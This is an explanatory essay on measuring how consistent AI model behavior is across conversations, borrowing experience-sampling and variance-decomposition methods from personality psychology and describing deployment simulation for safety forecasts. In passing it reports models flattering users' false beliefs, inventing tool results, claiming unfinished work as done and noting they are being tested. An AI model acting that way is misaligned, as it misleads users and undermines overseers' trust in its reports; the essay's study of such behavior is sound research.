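# Measuring how stable an AI model's behavior is when each conversation starts without memory

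## Traits, states and the difference a blank start makes

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies run the same model in many separate conversations, and its behavior varies. It may correct one user's mistake and go along with another's. A single conversation could be typical or a fluke, so finding out how the model behaves in general is a sampling problem. Personality psychologists have had the same problem with people for about a century. They distinguish a trait, which is a lasting tendency, from a state, which is how a person acts or feels at a given moment. To tell the two apart, they measure the same people many times in ordinary life and work out how much of the variation lies between people and how much lies within each person.

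The same design could show how far a behavior such as deception or rule-breaking reflects a model's disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions are present now. Researchers have tried parts of the design on models in separate studies, but the full design remains a proposal. It also needs to be adapted because a model, unlike a person, normally starts in a blank state, with nothing carried over from earlier conversations.

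### The quarrel over traits

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a review of the evidence on whether people behave consistently. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, traces that debate largely to Mischel's book. The research he reviewed assumed that people differ consistently in traits such as honesty. If one child is more honest than another in the classroom, she should also be more honest on the playground, even if both behave differently in the two places. Psychologists tested this by correlating people's behavior in one situation with their behavior in another. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and a correlation of 0 means behavior in the first situation doesn't help predict behavior in the second.

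The correlations in Mischel's review were low. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) puts their ceiling at about 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.3, behavior in one situation accounts for only 9 percent of the variance in another, so the most talkative person at a party will probably not be the most talkative person in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that traits do not exist. Mischel drew the narrower conclusion that personality is coherent, but that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places" for that coherence when they expected people to keep a stable rank across situations.

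Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 with an argument about measurement. Many passing influences affect what someone does on one occasion, so a single occasion is a poor sample of that person's behavior, just as one exam question is a poor sample of what a student knows. Epstein showed for several kinds of response that reliability increases as researchers average over more occasions. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* presents this result alongside earlier work with similar findings. People could vary a great deal from hour to hour and still differ reliably from one another in their average behavior.

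Mischel's correlations and Epstein's averages are compatible because they describe different quantities. To see both in the same people, a researcher must measure each person many times in the situations that person actually meets.

### Sampling behavior as it happens

Experience sampling supplies those measurements. The method dates from the 1970s, when researchers began signaling teenagers during the day and asking what they were thinking and feeling at that moment. Myin-Germeys and Kuppens (2022), in *The Open Handbook of Experience Sampling Methodology*, describe it as a structured diary that people fill in during their normal lives, soon after the experience. The timing matters because people who look back over a week give too much weight to its most intense moment and to how they feel while answering.

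Studies differ in what triggers a measurement. Signal-triggered designs use a device to prompt participants at unpredictable moments. Interval-triggered designs use fixed times, such as the start of every hour, which simplifies the statistics and raises the response rate but lets people prepare. Myin-Germeys and Kuppens's handbook gives the example of someone who puts off an argument with a spouse because a questionnaire is due in two minutes. Fixed times can also sample the same activity every day, such as lunch with colleagues. The usual compromise is to divide the day into equal blocks and prompt participants at a random moment in each. Event-triggered designs ask participants to report whenever a particular event happens, such as a panic attack. They capture rare events that timed prompts would miss, but they depend on participants to notice the event and start the report, and they record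 nothing between events.

Lindner, Stieger and colleagues (2023), in *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, ran a typical signal-triggered study. Their app prompted 962 people four times a day for six days, each time at a random moment within a two-hour window. Participants reported where they were, whom they were with and what they were doing, then described themselves over the last half hour by moving sliders between pairs of adjectives such as "quiet" and "talkative". The average participant completed 14 of the 24 possible reports. Some studies seek many more reports from each of fewer people. The handbook describes one that sent 1,474 questionnaires to a single man over 239 days while he came off antidepressants.

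Fleeson used this kind of data in 2001 to redefine "trait". Participants rated their current behavior several times a day on a scale of 1 to 7, and he plotted how often each person acted at each level. He defined a person's extraversion as that whole distribution, including its center and spread. A label like "moderately extraverted" describes only the center. The typical person's behavior varied more between occasions than average behavior varied between people, and about as much as their emotions did. These results supported the situationists. But when he averaged each person's ratings by week, the averages for one week correlated at around 0.9 with those for another, which supported Epstein. Fleeson later worked with Patrick Gallagher on a larger set of such studies. *How Stable, Really?* reports that behavior again varied more within people than between them, and that people's standing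 on a trait still predicted their overall level of the matching behavior.

Knowing someone's traits helps a good deal in forecasting their behavior over a month, but only a little in forecasting their behavior on a single afternoon. Anyone who claims that a person or a model "is" honest therefore has to specify which kind of forecast the claim is meant to support.

### Between, within, and the share of each

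Each observation is the sum of a person's average and that occasion's departure from it. Between-person variance is the variance of the averages, and within-person variance is the variance of the departures, calculated for each person and then averaged over people. Schuurman (2025), in *Types of variation*, warns that some psychologists use "between-person variance" for the variance of anything that differs across people, including their scores at one moment. The narrower definition is needed here because the two variances add up to the total only under that definition, provided that people's averages are not drifting over time.

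Suppose five people each rate their talkativeness five times on a scale from 0 to 20. Their averages are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean squared distance of these averages from 10 is 2, so the between-person variance is 2. Each person's ratings fall 4 below, 2 below, exactly at, 2 above and 4 above that person's average, which makes the within-person variance 8. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-person share of the total:

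ICC = between / (between + within) = 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2

One fifth of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between people, and four fifths from differences between moments for the same person. In a large population with these variances, 0.2 is also the expected correlation between two ratings of the same person at randomly chosen moments, so a low ICC and Mischel's low correlations are closely related. If each rating were replaced by an average over 36 independent moments, the correlation would rise to 0.9 without anyone in the example having to change.

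The ICC depends on how much people differ from each other as well as on how steady each person is. If the five averages were spread out to 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 and every departure stayed the same, the between-person variance would rise to 8 and the ICC to 0.5, even though no one had become steadier. The within-person variance includes real responses to circumstances as well as measurement error. Revelle and Wilt, in *Analyzing dynamic data* (2017), note that conventional analysis of variance usually treats all of it as error, although it is the main object of interest for anyone studying how people change from moment to moment.

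Revelle and Wilt also give a reason to separate the levels when looking for causes. In old British health statistics, districts with more vaccination seemed to have higher mortality, yet within districts vaccination reduced mortality. A pattern across group averages can reverse within the groups. Even if the models that refuse most often deceive least, it does not follow that any one model deceives less in the conversations where it refuses more.

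### What the figures look like for people

ICCs of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 are common for the momentary expression of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Lindner and colleagues found a mean of 0.23, with a range from 0.16 for extraversion to 0.26 for neuroticism and agreeableness. They cite two other studies with ICCs of 0.35 and 0.36.

The range is wider than those figures suggest. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) quote earlier values of 0.18 to 0.33, but their own 72,211 reports from 1,596 people gave 0.48 to 0.58. Among older adults, *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports 0.31 to 0.55 for behaviors and higher values for inner experiences. The ICC depends on the sample, the questions and people's daily routines, all of which differ across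 these studies. The human figures are a reminder that a person can have a recognizable character even when most variation in momentary behavior is within people rather than between them, but they are not a target for models.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to written text. They collected 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user, each from a different forum. They extracted features from every post, once with word lists and once with a language model, and then had GPT-4o answer standard psychological questionnaires as if it were the post's author. Averaged over 26 scales, the between-person share was 26 percent with the word-list features and 28 percent with the language-model features. These figures describe human writers, with GPT-4o as the measuring instrument. Harry and colleagues also tested how language models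 respond to different kinds of user, but they did not split the variance of any model's behavior.

The result agrees closely with the diary studies, but that agreement may make it look more reliable than it is. The two routes' scores for the same trait in the same post correlated at only 0.06 on average, though the overall shape of a post's profile matched much better, at 0.71. Three posts per person is also very few. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error in the users' averages inflates the between-person share, and they call 26 percent a likely upper bound.

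Mistaking random variation in people's average scores for real differences between them could inflate the between-person share. Suppose posts carried no stable trace of who wrote them, and each score varied at random with a variance of 1. Averages of three such scores would still have a variance of 1/3, and a calculation that made this mistake would return (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 0.25. The values for single scales run from 0.25 to 0.31. The random-effects model that Harry and colleagues name as their method would normally remove this error, but if the way they computed the estimate left it in, the true between-person share in these posts could be close to zero. Anyone who scores a model on three conversations and compares the averages could make the same error.

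### How a model produces a reply

What a language model writes depends on its weights, its context and chance. The weights are numbers, usually many billions of them, set during training. Ordinary use does not change them, so one version of a model starts every conversation with the same weights. The context is everything that goes into the model in a conversation: the user's messages, any files, the results of any tools, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that usually come from the company running the service.

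Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses these tokens and its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and at some point in the reply the model gives "promising" a probability of 60 percent and "risky" 40 percent. Two runs on the same context can draw different words there. The rest of the reply builds on the word drawn, so a single draw can determine whether the user gets praise or a warning.

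When the user writes again, the model takes the whole conversation so far as its context, so its reply can refer to something said ten minutes earlier. Services often store intermediate results to save computation, but the earlier text is still part of the context. When the user opens a new conversation, the context starts over. Some products insert stored notes from earlier conversations, so the start is no longer blank, but the model receives these notes as context, like any other text.

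If a single version of a model behaves differently in two conversations, the difference can come only from the context or from random sampling. A person's self-rating can differ from their average for many more reasons, including the meeting they are in, what happened the night before, a quarrel last month or a mistake in entering the rating, and no diary records them all.

### Carrying the design across

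The units in these statistics don't have to be people. Schuurman mentions organizations, countries and pairs of people as alternatives, and a model can also be the unit. The parts correspond as follows.

| Study of people | Study of models |
|---|---|
| Person | Unit, such as a model version, or a model with a given system prompt |
| Occasion | Conversation, from first input to last output |
| Situation | Context |
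| Signal and the questionnaire it brings up | Probe: a question, a task or a grading of the transcript |
| State | Behavior in one conversation |
| Trait | Disposition |

Between-person variance becomes between-model variance, or how much models differ in their average behavior, and within-person variance becomes within-model variance, or how much one model's behavior varies from one conversation to another.

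The largest loss in moving experience sampling from people to models is the study of change over time. Much of experience sampling concerns sequences, such as whether anger at noon predicts anger at two o'clock, or how long a low mood lasts. The study of the man coming off antidepressants tested whether his emotions became more self-perpetuating before a relapse into depression. Such questions don't apply across separate conversations that begin blank, because the model carries no mood, fatigue or lesson from one to the next. Shuffling a thousand of its conversations would lose no information about how one affected another through the model. Conversations with the same user can still resemble each other, because someone annoyed by Monday's answer may write more sharply on Tuesday. This dependence comes from what the user puts in the context, and an analysis that treats all conversations as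 unrelated will overstate the amount of evidence.

Starting without memory also avoids some problems with studying people. Repeated questions can change how people behave, and people grow tired of answering; Lindner and colleagues received only about 60 percent of the possible reports. A probe in one conversation doesn't affect the model's next one. It can still change the conversation it appears in, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

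A researcher who has kept the full context of a conversation can routinely run the same model on it again fifty times, and only the random draws can differ. A psychologist cannot do this with people, because no participant can be returned to an earlier moment in the same state and circumstances, with no memory of the first time. The record has to include the system prompt and everything that tools returned, and the model must be the same version, since a provider can change what runs behind a familiar product name. Small numerical differences between computing runs can also alter a reply, though these amount to one more source of chance. Replay therefore lets researchers separate the effect of the moment from chance, which are mixed together in human data.

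A researcher can also run a second model on exactly the same context, which is hard to do with people. In daily life, people differ both in the situations they meet and in how they interpret them. A person who reports a tense week may have had one, or may find tension everywhere. Bauditz and colleagues designed two studies around this difficulty. To hold the situations roughly constant, they brought 189 people into standardized online group sessions, but the discussions could still take different turns. Models in use have the same confound, because one may serve mostly programmers and another mostly lonely teenagers, but a researcher can make the opening situation identical for both.

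A sycophantic model, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear, might endorse a user's false belief in 10 percent of conversations. It could have a one in ten chance of doing so in every conversation, or it could do so every time in a tenth of conversations, such as those in which the user sounds upset, and never in the rest. Replaying each conversation twenty times would produce about two endorsements per conversation in the first case, and either twenty or none in the second. A developer who found the second pattern would know where to look for the fault. Running other models on the same conversations might then show whether nearly all of them endorse upset users' false beliefs or only this one does. For any behavior that bears on safety, developers need to know how much depends on the model and how much on the conversation.

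## What stands in for the person

Between-person variance requires several people, and a deployed model counts as only one. It may be running in a million conversations at once, but they all use the same weights, and a single average has no variance. A researcher who wants to split the variation in the model's behavior must first decide what to compare it with. Other models are the obvious choice, but the researcher can also compare the same model across versions, system prompts, sampling settings or users.

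A thousand conversations with one model are a thousand observations of one participant. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is one response in one session, from the unit of analysis, which is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Analyzing the conversations as a thousand participants, an error statisticians call pseudoreplication, presents a precise estimate of one model's behavior as a finding about language models in general. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) likewise argues that simulated speakers running on one model are not independent, so results generalize only to that model, with the same settings and similar prompts. Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because newer models often derive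 from older ones or train on text that older ones generated.

The table lists the candidates. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software draws less likely words, and a seed is a number that determines the sequence of random draws.

| Unit | "Between" means | "Within" means | Safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Differences in models' average behavior | Variation across one model's conversations | Which model should a hospital use? |
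| Versions of one model | Shifts in the average from release to release | Variation across one release's conversations | Do the old safety tests still apply after an update? |
| System prompts or personas | Differences in one model's average under different instructions | Variation across conversations under the same instructions | Can a customer's instructions undo safe behavior? |
| Temperatures or seeds | Differences in one model's average at different settings | Variation across conversations at one setting | Does a result obtained at one setting hold at another? |
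| Users | Differences in how one model treats different people on average | Variation across one person's conversations | Does the harm fall on a few people? |

### The candidates in practice

Models from the same family tend to behave alike. *AgentHabit* (2026) profiles models' behavior on 86 everyday tasks. In one test, it built a model's profile from a random tenth of the tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the rest. The closest match was the same model 80 percent of the time and came from the same family 99 percent of the time. A panel of four models from one company therefore provides much less information about models in general than a panel of four unrelated models would.

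A small variance between versions of one model is usually desirable, because it suggests that updates did not change the model's average behavior much. Developers seldom have enough versions to estimate this variance well, so a developer with three releases learns more by listing the three averages.

Researchers can easily write hundreds of personas, which are system prompts that tell the model to act as a certain kind of person. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) treats personas as the people in the analysis. The researchers gave each persona attributes such as a political ideology, a country and a social class, took three samples of text from each, and calculated ICCs for seven features of the language. The mean ICC was 0.505 for the most consistent model, Qwen3-4B, and 0.166 for the least, MiniMax-M2-Her. Most of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's language was sampling noise unrelated to the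 persona. A high ICC can be good or bad for safety, because a model that reliably follows an instruction to be careful with teenagers may just as reliably follow an instruction to play down risks.

These values should not be compared with the human ones, because "within" covers only repeated samples in that calculation, whereas a person's diary also covers changes of situation. Personas also behave less like people than their descriptions suggest. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) compared simulated people with real ones and found that fixed personas acted almost the same in every situation, while the real people varied far more. A persona can still be a sensible unit when it corresponds to a product, such as a tutoring service and a companion app that run on the same model, though any difference between the two products will partly reflect who uses them.

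Temperature is a reasonable unit because a developer chooses it and may test a model at one value and sell it at another. Seeds are a poor unit because a seed that favors a refusal in one conversation has no tendency to favor refusals in the next, so the averages for different seeds converge as conversations accumulate. Changing the seed on an identical context is a form of replay, and it measures chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, with five seeds per prompt at each temperature. At temperature 0, where the software is supposed to take the most likely token every time, the decision to refuse or comply still changed between seeds on 5 to 12 percent of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed on 12 to 24 percent. The models refused most prompts consistently, and the changes were concentrated in a smaller, borderline group that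 can't be identified by running each prompt once.

Differences between users matter because the same average rate of harm can be spread across all users or concentrated in a few. Suppose a model encourages a delusion in 1 percent of conversations. If these conversations are scattered across all users, the between-user variance is close to zero. If they all involve the same 1 percent of users, nearly all the variance is between users, and the developer has a different and probably more urgent problem. When conversations start without memory, the difference must come from these users' contexts.

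Even a researcher with no interest in users has to correct for the resemblance between one person's conversations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ICC × (observations per group − 1)

With 20 conversations from each of 50 users and an ICC of 0.2 between users, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19, or 4.8. The thousand conversations then carry about as much information about the model's average as 208 independent ones.

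### One set of scores, three answers

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) crossed two of these candidates, model and persona. It gave each of five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations responded to a set of scenarios and also served as judges. A judge saw two responses to the same scenario, without being told which combinations had written them, and decided which better fitted a written list of criteria for kindness. These comparisons produced a trust score for each combination, with more weight given to judges that themselves scored well.

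The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the trust scores and the model for the other 21 percent. Chang and colleagues take the 21 percent as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

The calculation averaged each model's five scores, took the variance of the five averages as the model's share, and assigned the rest to the persona. The persona's share therefore combines the effect a persona has on every model, as when the empathetic prompt makes all five kinder, with the model-by-context interaction, as when the corporate prompt makes one model much colder and barely changes another. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared effect accounts for 60 of the 79 points and the interaction for 19. From the same 25 scores, an analyst who treats models as the units would report that 21 percent of the variance is between units, and one who treats personas as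 the units would report 60 percent. One who treats each combination of model and persona as a unit would report 100 percent, because each combination has only one score.

The 21 percent is also weaker evidence of lasting dispositions than it looks. If someone shuffled the 25 scores at random among the combinations, chance differences between the five model averages would still account for 4/24 of the variance on average, or about 17 percent. Chance would account for less if the personas had strong effects on all models alike, so these data may well contain a real model effect. Finding out would require checking whether the models keep roughly the same order under every persona, which a two-way split of the variance cannot show.

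Each trust score summarizes many conversations, so it leaves out the variation from one conversation to the next. The 21 percent is therefore a different quantity from the ICC of about 0.2 that diary studies find in people, despite the similar size. The 21 percent also depends on the choice of personas. An empathetic prompt and a corporate one are likely to differ in kindness, and using five rewordings of the neutral prompt instead would have made the persona's share much smaller.

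### The panel sets the ICC

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics* that a raw score on a psychological test becomes meaningful when the tester compares it with the scores of a norm group, a representative sample of people. There is no agreed population of models from which to draw such a sample. A panel of models usually consists of whichever ones the researcher could access and afford.

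Suppose a model's behavior varies from conversation to conversation with a variance of 10, and so does the behavior of every model anyone might compare it with. A researcher first places it among near-identical siblings whose averages have a variance of 1, then in a diverse panel whose averages have a variance of 10:

Siblings: ICC = 1 / (1 + 10) = 0.09

Diverse panel: ICC = 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5

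The model's output is the same in both panels. In the first panel, knowing which model produced a conversation gives you almost no information about how it went, while in the second it gives you a good deal. Both figures are correct, but neither is a property of the model. A developer who wanted to advertise a "strong, consistent character" could raise the ICC by adding a few competitors that behave unusually to the panel.

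Even with one panel of models, the ICC differs from behavior to behavior. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ICCs across six models of 0.361 for hallucinations while reading, 0.491 for accuracy in a recognition task and 0.044 for ratings of relatedness. For the first two, the variance not due to differences between models is fixed at 3.29, the constant that standard logistic regression assigns to the chance part of any yes-or-no outcome. The gap between 0.361 and 0.491 therefore comes entirely from how far apart the six models were, so it doesn't show which behavior was steadier. The researchers warn that six models are too few for precise estimates.

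According to *GYROval*, the usual methods for grouped data need about 50 groups to work well, and in a ranking of models each model is a group. With 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5 percent false-positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent. Few studies of model behavior cover 50 models, and those that do often count many models from the same family.

The within-model variance, the other half of the ratio, can also mislead. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), a study of how models react to random disturbances of their input, warns against measuring it on an average over the whole dataset. Such an average varies less as the dataset grows, so the ICC rises with the amount of data. The study compares this to judging whether two people are the same height by whether the difference falls within the tape measure's error, since a more precise tape would change the answer. In the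 example above, averages of 100 independent conversations would have a within-model variance of 0.1, and the siblings' ICC would rise from 0.09 to 0.91. The higher figure describes how well the averages separate the siblings, so it is useful for ranking them but not for predicting a single conversation.

Scores based on comparisons can shift with the panel even without an ICC. Chang and colleagues rated four models for kindness, then added two Claude models to the panel and rated them all again, holding the average of the original four constant. Grok 4's rating fell from 1501 to 1478, while the other three barely moved. The drop was small, but it came from new rivals and new judges. For these reasons, a report of an ICC should list the models in the panel and give both variances in their original units, so readers can see which one is responsible for the ratio.

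### Steady and distinctive

A behavior is stable if a model does much the same thing from one conversation to the next, and distinctive if other models behave differently. The ICC mixes the two, but a behavior that matters for safety can be high on one and low on the other.

One panel of models can have a higher ICC than another even though its models behave less consistently. Suppose every model in the first panel refuses a certain dangerous request 99 percent of the time. The between-model variance is zero, so the true ICC is also zero, and an estimate from a real sample would be near zero. Yet any two conversations with the same model have a 98 percent chance of ending the same way. Now suppose the second panel has two models, one that refuses 20 percent of the time and one that refuses 80 percent of the time. The between-model variance is 0.09 and the within-model variance is 0.16, so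 the ICC is 0.36, but two conversations with the same model end the same way only 68 percent of the time.

Training may often make models more alike. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes how training for agreeableness can push models' answers to flattering questionnaire items close to the top of the scale, which reduces the variance. If every developer trains against the same failures and toward the same manners, models will differ little on the behaviors developers care about most, and the ICC for those behaviors will be low.

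The ICC also fails to reveal faults that all models share. If all models go along with the false beliefs of upset users, the ICC for that behavior will be close to zero, and a researcher who uses the ICC to choose which behaviors to study will drop it. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 80 models and kept only features with an ICC of at least 0.10. This rule is sensible for telling models apart but would be a bad one for finding dangers.

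Someone deciding whether to deploy a model mostly needs to know how often it shows the harmful behavior and how much that rate varies with context. Both can be measured without testing a second model. The within-model variance should also be measured on that model rather than taken from a panel average, because an average of 10 may come from one model at 2 and another at 18.

### Why a pattern across models may fail inside one

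The British vaccination figures showed that a pattern across groups can reverse within them. Peter Molenaar's *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004) makes a general argument about such mismatches in psychology.

Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, sets out the argument with a cube of data whose three axes are people, variables and occasions. One slice of the cube contains many people on a single occasion, and the variation in it is inter-individual. Another slice contains one person on many occasions, and the variation in that one is intra-individual. Psychologists have mostly analyzed the first slice and applied the results to individuals. Molenaar asks when the two slices must have the same structure, meaning the same correlations and the same underlying factors. He takes the answer from ergodic theory, a branch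 of mathematics with roots in the physics of heat. For normally distributed processes there are two conditions:

1. The process is stationary. Its average stays constant, it has no cycles, and the dependence between two moments is a matter only of how far apart they are.
2. The process is homogeneous across people. Everyone follows exactly the same model, with the same parameters.

If either condition fails, the process is non-ergodic and there is "no lawful relation" between the two structures, though they may happen to agree. People learn, grow up and get used to things, so Molenaar thinks central psychological processes almost never meet the first condition. In 2004 he concluded that psychology lacked "the scientific study of the individual".

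Even small departures from the conditions can make the pattern across people the reverse of the pattern within each person. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a researcher who asks several people to keep a diary of their drinking and anxiety. Each person becomes less anxious after a drink, by the same amount. The researcher then surveys a large group on a single evening and finds that the people who drank more are more anxious. The pattern reverses solely because average drinking and anxiety differ from person to person.

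A deployed model satisfies the first condition better than any person could. If its weights are fixed, each conversation starts without memory, and the mix of traffic stays the same, its 900,000th conversation comes from the same distribution as its first. If the conversations are also independent, then as their number grows, their average approaches the model's expected behavior on that traffic, and the measured variance and correlation between two behaviors also approach their true values. This averaging is consistent with Molenaar's argument, since he called for studying single individuals, and here there is no aging to complicate the study. The result stops describing a single process if the traffic changes, as it might when schools reopen in September, or if the provider replaces the model.

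The second condition, homogeneity, requires every model to have the same average, so it fails whenever the between-model variance is above zero. If a study finds that models have distinctive dispositions, patterns across its models need not hold within any one of them. The factors that Zhao and colleagues extracted from their models' averages, for example, describe how models differ from each other, and the features that make up a factor may not rise and fall together across one model's conversations.

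Suppose three models have average scores of 2, 5 and 8 for giving warnings, and 8, 5 and 2 for agreeing with users' false claims. Across models, the correlation is −1. Suppose also that each model has three conversations, and that both scores are one point below the model's average with a calm user, equal to it with a worried user and one point above it with a distraught user. Within every model, the correlation is +1, because distress brings out both behaviors. A developer who relied on the correlation across models would take a warning as a sign that the model was standing up to the user, and would miss the conversations in which it agreed with false claims most.

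Pooling all nine conversations gives a correlation of −0.8. Schuurman explains that a pooled correlation mixes the correlation between units (here, models) with the average correlation within them, weighted by how much variance lies at each level. If the three models were more alike, with averages of 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for warnings and 5.5, 5 and 4.5 for agreement, the pooled correlation would be +0.6. Choosing a different panel of models would therefore change the sign, even if every model still responded to distress in the same way.

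Evidence from one level can still bear on the other, even though Molenaar's argument rules out inferring one directly from the other. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing different people. They propose stating a theory precisely enough to derive its predictions at each level, then testing both. Suppose the theory is that rewarding a model for users' approval teaches it to give people what they seem to want. Models that received more of this training should then flatter more on average, and any one of them should flatter more in conversations where the user is clearly hoping for praise. If only the first prediction held, the theory would need changing. The second is much easier to test on a model than on a person, because a researcher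 can take a real conversation, change only the signs of what the user hopes to hear, and run it again.

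## Sampling conversations from real use

Editing a real conversation and rerunning it shows how a model reacts to the edit, but not how often that situation comes up. A claim about a model's general behavior describes an average over many conversations, and that average depends on which conversations are included.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report how often the same models gave unsafe replies in two very different samples. One, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that drew bad replies from earlier models, and the other is ordinary ChatGPT traffic. In the sexual-content category of Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies 6.7 percent of the time. In ordinary traffic, forbidden sexual content appeared in 110 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.11 percent. Models can also rank differently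 on the two samples. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate on Challenging Prompts fell from 6.6 to 3.9 percent, while the rate in traffic rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

A sample of ordinary traffic can legitimately count either messages or conversations, but the two measure different things. Williams and colleagues draw users' messages at random, so a conversation with eleven messages is eleven times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. Signaling people at random moments in their day has a similar effect, since more signals arrive during a three-hour meeting than during a phone call. Suppose 900 conversations have one message and 100 have eleven, and the model makes up a fact in 2 percent of its replies in the long conversations and never in the short ones. Then 1.1 percent of replies contain a made-up fact, but about 2 percent of conversations do.

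### Random, regular and event-triggered samples

Psychologists choose between timed and event-triggered reports partly to limit the burden on participants. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) found that students who received nine questionnaires a day instead of three felt more burdened, but their answers varied just as much. In a second experiment, a questionnaire of 82 items instead of 33 reduced the variation in each student's mood ratings, so the longer questionnaire changed what the study was measuring. A model's conversations are already in the company's logs, so the sample is limited mainly by the cost of computing and grading and by users' privacy.

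Randomly sampling conversations from the logs is the counterpart of signal-triggered sampling and the natural choice for estimating an overall rate. Unlike signal-triggered sampling, it does not lose observations because a participant was too busy to respond.

Sampling at fixed intervals has one fewer drawback for models than for human subjects, because a model cannot anticipate a measurement and prepare for it. But the intervals can coincide with patterns in traffic. If businesses schedule automated jobs on the hour, a sample taken at exactly nine, ten and eleven o'clock will contain too many of those jobs. The usual compromise in human studies, sampling at a random moment within each block of time, works for logs too. An analyst who takes the same number of conversations from every hour must then weight each hour by its traffic, or the middle of the night will count as much as the middle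 of the afternoon. Regular sampling is most useful for tracking change, such as a gradual rise in how often a behavior occurs after the provider edits the system prompt.

An event-triggered sample collects every conversation in which a particular event occurs, such as a tool failure. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behavior, so these conversations are worth examining closely. Software can find a tool's error message in a log, so the sample doesn't depend on anyone noticing and reporting the failure. The sample gives a conditional rate, which is how often the model behaves a certain way when the event occurs. If tools fail in 2 percent of conversations, and the model invents the missing result in 5 percent of those, then tool failures lead to invented results in 0.1 percent of all conversations.

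The trigger for sampling should be something in the context rather than the bad behavior itself. Challenging Prompts in effect uses an earlier model's failure as the trigger. Some of those failures happened by chance, so even an unchanged model would do better on a second attempt. The sample might also miss a fault that only the new model has, because no older model failed in the situations that bring it out.

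### Simulating a deployment

Before release, a new model has no traffic to sample. Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues developed, borrows the traffic of the model it will replace. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
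2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior, and another AI model applies it to the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score the new model's real traffic, and the researchers compare the rates with the forecasts.

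If the sampled message is not the user's first, the new model continues a conversation that already contains the old model's replies. It writes only one reply, so the simulation leaves out how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

They tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out a chain of thought, or working notes, before they reply. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, from a two-week window that began a week after its release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast rates for 20 categories. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouragement of delusions.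 The other nine included cases where the model claimed to have finished work it had not done, misstated what a tool returned, or mentioned in its chain of thought that it was in a test.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use these later forecasts. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 analyses were retrospective.

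### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across 60 pairs of a category and a deployment. The correlation was measured on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 2 to 4 the same as a doubling from 200 to 400. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

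The forecasts correlate with the real rates at 0.88 across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, which is less impressive than it looks because the categories differ so much in frequency. GPT-5.4 made factual claims that its chain of thought contradicted in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and produced extremist content in fewer than 5. GPT-5.2 showed the same kind of gap, so it could be expected without a simulation. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a correlation of 0.87.

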